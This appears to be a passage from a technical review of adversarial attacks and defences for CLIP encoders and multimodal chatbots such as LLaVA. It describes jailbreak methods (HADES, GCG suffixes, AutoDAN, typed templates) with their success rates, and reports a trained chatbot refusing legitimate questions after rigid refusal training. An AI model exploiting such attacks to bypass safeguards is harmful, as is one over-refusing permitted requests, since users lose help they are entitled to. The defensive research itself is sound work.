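Robust training limits the difference between φ(z), the vector for the altered image, and φ(x), the vector for the original. It does not restrict the content of φ(x). If the original image shows a printed request or a violent scene, even a perfectly stable encoder passes that content to the language model. Removing it would make the encoder less useful, since people also need chatbots to read signs and describe upsetting photographs. Refusals should therefore come from the language model or a separate filter.

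A request typed into the chat is even further out of reach, because it doesn't pass through the image encoder at all.

The HADES results fit this account. Even with Sim-CLIP+, the attack succeeded between 64% and 74% of the time. The improvement over the original CLIP probably came mostly from weakening the optimised perturbation in the full version of the attack. Malik and colleagues tested a version without that perturbation in 2025, using the same judge and a LLaVA that also runs on Vicuna-7B:

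| HADES, violence category | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP or Sim-CLIP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the perturbation (Hossain and Imteaj) | 96.0% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| Without it (Malik and colleagues) | 77.2% | 72.3% | 72.7% |

The robust encoder lowered the success rate of attacks on the chatbot by 24 points when they included a perturbation and by less than 5 when they didn't. The defended chatbot's rate was about 72% in both cases, as expected if the encoder cancelled the perturbation and left the visible content untouched. The two studies used different set-ups, so the close agreement could partly be luck.

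Resistance to perturbations cannot explain the small reduction in attack success that remains when images have no perturbation. Over all four categories in the 2025 test, success fell from about 62% with the original CLIP to 56% with either FARE or Sim-CLIP. Robust encoders may read printed words less well, causing the chatbot to miss part of the harmful request. Their lower TextVQA scores make this plausible. Such misreading could be mistaken for safety under scoring like Hossain and Imteaj's for ImgJP, which counts an irrelevant answer as a blocked attack.

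Poor reading of printed text can't fully explain how often HADES succeeds, though. In the 2025 tests, FARE scored 33.4% on TextVQA and Sim-CLIP 24.9%, yet HADES succeeded equally often against both. AdvXL-G read about as badly as Sim-CLIP, at 24.3%, but HADES succeeded against it only 48% of the time. Asking each chatbot to transcribe the printed words before answering would show how often it refused a request it had read and how often it failed to read the request.

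## Protecting the text encoder

Many systems other than chatbots use CLIP's text encoder. Image search engines encode the user's query with it, zero-shot classifiers encode the category names, and Stable Diffusion generates images from the vectors it produces for a prompt. FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP leave the text encoder unchanged, so anyone who can alter the text can still shift the resulting vector.

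*Robustness in Both Domains* shows this with AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics. CLIP sorts the articles by comparing each one's text vector with the vectors of four pictures, one per topic. When an attacker could change one character per article, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 44.7% with the original CLIP, and from 78.7% to 44.5% with a FARE image encoder.

### Why letters are harder than pixels

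PGD works on images because it can change pixel values by small amounts, but it can't change letters that way. An attacker can compute a gradient for the vectors that represent letters or tokens, but a small step along it ends at a vector that matches no letter or token. The attacker therefore has to try actual edits to the text and compare the results.

A single edit to a caption of m characters can replace one of the m characters or insert a new one in one of the m + 1 gaps, which gives 2m + 1 positions. For a 38-character caption and a keyboard of 95 symbols, there are 77 × 95, or about 7,300, single edits to try, and tens of millions of pairs.

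Text also has no equivalent of an imperceptible change to an image. Changing one letter can turn "bear" into "beer" or "stop sign" into "shop sign", and an encoder should produce a different vector when the meaning changes. Attacks that swap whole tokens can also change the meaning of a sentence, and *Robustness in Both Domains* cites a study in which 56.5% of them did.

### How LEAF finds its edits

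The paper's method is LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). Three of FARE's four developers worked on it. LEAF trains on captions with one character inserted, deleted or replaced, which is a Levenshtein distance of one. The edit must also reduce the number of English words in the caption, according to a dictionary. This rules out "beer", which replaces one word with another.

The caption "a person riding a surf board on a wave" has nine English words. LEAF picks 50 slots in it at random, tries a space in each, and encodes the 50 resulting captions. If the vector moves furthest when the space replaces the "s" of "surf", LEAF then tries 50 random characters in that slot and keeps the allowed edit that moves the vector furthest. The distances below are invented.

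| Edited phrase | English words in caption | Allowed | Squared distance from the original vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| turf board | 9 | no | 40 |
| qurf board | 8 | yes | 21 |
| #urf board | 8 | yes | **28** |

Training then pulls the vector of "a person riding a #urf board on a wave" back toward the original caption's vector. The search needs no random start because it compares finished edits and doesn't depend on the gradient at the unaltered caption. Levenshtein distance also counts deletions, but the printed algorithm only replaces and inserts characters.

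LEAF's search encodes 100 candidates per caption, regardless of length, and can process a batch at once. On a small CLIP model, it took 3.2 seconds to attack 128 captions. Charmer, an earlier and more thorough search, took 15.2 seconds in its fastest version and 118 seconds in a fuller one. After one pass of training, accuracy on attacked articles was 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with either version of Charmer.

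### A loss that keeps the encoder compatible

LEAF uses FARE's frozen-target loss with captions in place of images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{S_i'}\ \|\psi_\theta(S_i')-\psi_{\mathrm{Org}}(S_i)\|_2^2.$$

Here S′ᵢ ranges over the allowed edits of caption Sᵢ. The new text encoder's vectors stay close to the original CLIP's, so they still match the vectors from CLIP's image encoder and from a FARE encoder, which is also trained to stay close to the original CLIP's vectors. A developer can therefore train the two encoders separately and combine them afterwards, or put the new text encoder into an image generator without retraining the rest.

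The loss gives a less direct guarantee for image generators because it constrains one summary vector per caption, while Stable Diffusion uses a vector for every token, much as LLaVA uses one for every image patch.

On AG-News, training reduced the average squared distance between attacked and original vectors from 58.4 to 23.6 for edits that obey the word rule. The vectors of unaltered sentences moved by 6.8. FARE reduced the distance much more in the same test on images, from 789.7 to 56.4.

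The run made 30 passes over 80,000 web captions on a single A100 GPU. With a FARE image encoder, training without the word rule lowered ImageNet accuracy on unaltered images from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it lowered accuracy only to 72.6%. An encoder that learns to ignore the difference between "bear" and "beer" will also confuse class names. In a check on ten ImageNet classes, the class-name vectors moved closer together as the unrestricted training attack got stronger, which is a mild form of collapse.

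### Classification, retrieval and image generation

The classification test covers all four combinations of ViT-L/14 encoders. The image attack has a radius of 2/255, and the text attack changes one character without the word rule.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, unaltered | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | **76.4%** | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
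| FARE | Original | 74.7% | **47.6%** | **78.7%** | 44.5% |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | **63.2%** |

Only the last pair resists both attacks. Adding LEAF to FARE lowers accuracy on ImageNet images by about two points and raises it on attacked articles by almost 19. Just over half of that gain doesn't depend on the search, since training on one random edit per caption raised accuracy on attacked articles to 54.4%.

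Sentiment is harder to protect. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews where guessing would score 50%, the robust pair scored 71.9% on unaltered text and 23.2% after a one-character edit. That is better than the original CLIP's 6.8% after one edit, but an attacker could still overturn about two thirds of the robust pair's correct answers.

For retrieval, the attacker edited 1,000 COCO search queries under the word rule, pushing each toward an unrelated sentence such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The scores are the share of queries that ranked the right picture first. In the robust models, both encoders are hardened.

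| Model | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, original | **49.1%** | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| ViT-L/14, robust | 48.7% | **45.1%** | **40.2%** |
| ViT-g/14, original | **60.6%** | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| ViT-g/14, robust | 56.0% | **52.3%** | **48.7%** |

This protection barely lowers the smaller model's performance on ordinary queries, but it lowers the larger model's by nearly five points. An attack designed only to push the right picture down the ranking might do more damage than one with a fixed target sentence.

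The gains are smaller in image generation. A separate CLIP model scored how well each generated picture matched the original caption. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, two edits lowered the score from 31.5 to 23.0 with the original text encoder and from 31.0 to 25.2 with LEAF. With the larger SDXL, the score fell from 31.9 to 24.7 with the original encoder and from 31.8 to 27.1 with LEAF. Some pictures made with the original encoder showed the wrong subject entirely, such as a footballer instead of a grizzly bear.

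Text is also easier to reconstruct from the robust encoder's vectors. For ViT-L/14, caption reconstruction recovered 46.4% of the words with the robust encoder and 34.4% with the original. The paper presents this as a gain in interpretability, but it would be a drawback for anyone who stores vectors of private text.

### Attacking image and text together

FARE and LEAF harden the encoders separately, and the LEAF experiments don't include an attacker who changes both the image and the text. Such an attacker can succeed even when changing either input alone fails. Suppose the right caption's cosine with a photograph is 0.05 higher than the next caption's. If altering the image and editing the text can each narrow that gap by 0.03, neither is enough alone, but together they can put the wrong caption first.

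*VLATTACK* (2023) also argues that changing only one input often fails to break the link between image and text. Co-Attack, from *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022), coordinates changes to both. It replaces tokens in the text, then alters the image to push its vector away from those of the altered text and the original image.

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained both encoders at once. Their method, MMCoA, matches attacked images to clean text and attacked text to clean images. On ImageNet, with images attacked at 1/255 and one token replaced in each label, they got:

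| Method | Unaltered | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA | **67.8%** | **46.6%** | **41.3%** | **30.0%** |

TeCoA looks robust only when the text is left unchanged. However, the original CLIP did slightly better under the combined image and text attack than under the image attack alone, so the combined attack was not as strong as it could have been. It alters the image and text independently, so the changes can partly cancel each other.

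The text attack is also questionable, because it mostly replaces the class name, and the new label may mean something else. MMCoA may have learned substitutions specific to ImageNet. When Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on 14 other datasets under both attacks, MMCoA averaged 21.9% and TeCoA 20.5%.

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025) use text attacks differently in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*. They make 20 varied copies of each image, and for each class they write 20 rewordings of the prompt and 20 negated prompts, such as "This is not a photo of a lion". Training aligns the main directions in which the image vectors vary with those of the matching prompts, and pushes them away from the negated prompts and other classes.

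The training attack takes three gradient steps on the pixels and on the vectors of the words around the class name. The attack can use gradients because it changes vectors rather than letters, but the changed vectors don't correspond to text anyone could type. Training updates only the image encoder, so the text attack serves as a training aid. In a related approach, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* uses the pretrained text encoder's responses to small changes in its input vectors to limit how far image vectors drift.

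Dong and colleagues' method, AoS, had the best averages over 15 datasets:

| Method | Unaltered | Image attack, 1/255 | Text attack | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 38.9% | 36.2% | 25.9% |
| FARE | 59.7% | 37.9% | 35.8% | 25.1% |
| AoS | **61.7%** | **43.9%** | **40.8%** | **30.2%** |

The joint attack lowers every score by at least ten points more than either single attack does, but this doesn't prove that the combination finds new weaknesses. AoS keeps 71% of its correct answers under the image attack and 66% under the text attack. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, 47% of the correct answers would survive both, for an accuracy of 29.0%. That is close to the 30.2% under Co-Attack, assuming both image attacks use the same radius. A better test would count the images that the model gets right under each attack alone but wrong under the two together.

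### Prompts typed to a chatbot

A robust CLIP text encoder, such as one trained with LEAF, does not protect LLaVA or OpenFlamingo from adversarial text that a user types, because these models contain only CLIP's image encoder. Their language models tokenize and embed the typed text themselves.

Making the image encoder robust doesn't help with typed attacks either. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 with three kinds of typed jailbreak and two that put harmful content in the picture. Their own defence, ProEAT (later renamed E²AT), trains the language model and the layers connecting it to the image encoder. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

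| Defence | Typed: logic | Typed: persuasion | Typed: template | Image: printed request | Image: related picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25% | 69% | 36% | 32% |
| Robust CLIP image encoder | 68% | 28% | 64% | 34% | 25% |
| VLGuard | 5% | **1%** | 50% | **0%** | **0%** |
| E²AT | **0%** | **1%** | **8%** | 18% | **0%** |

E²AT's training attack changes an image by up to 8/255 and adds a string of tokens to a harmful question, both chosen to make a harmful answer more likely. It finds the string with GCG, which uses gradients to suggest token swaps. The model learns to refuse the attacked pair while also training on ordinary conversations, and E²AT gives more weight to whichever of the two losses is currently larger.

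VLGuard fine-tunes the chatbot on safe and unsafe examples without searching for attacks, yet it blocks nearly all attacks except the templates. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from teaching the language model to refuse. An ablation on Bunny, a smaller chatbot, supports this. After one pass of training, attacks succeeded 27% of the time on average when training used only text attacks, 7% when it used only image attacks, and 2% in the best run that used both. Image-only training reduced the success rate of typed logic attacks to zero, although its training attack never altered the text.

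The defence also worked against a text attack that wasn't used in training. AutoDAN, which writes fluent jailbreak prompts, succeeded in all 100 attempts on the original LLaVA and in 8 on the version trained with the defence.

The wording of the training refusals affects ordinary use. When every refusal began "I'm sorry, but I can't", LLaVA started refusing legitimate questions, and its score on a test of general usefulness fell from 54.5% before training to 50.5%. When GPT-4 wrote varied refusals instead, the score rose to 57.7%.
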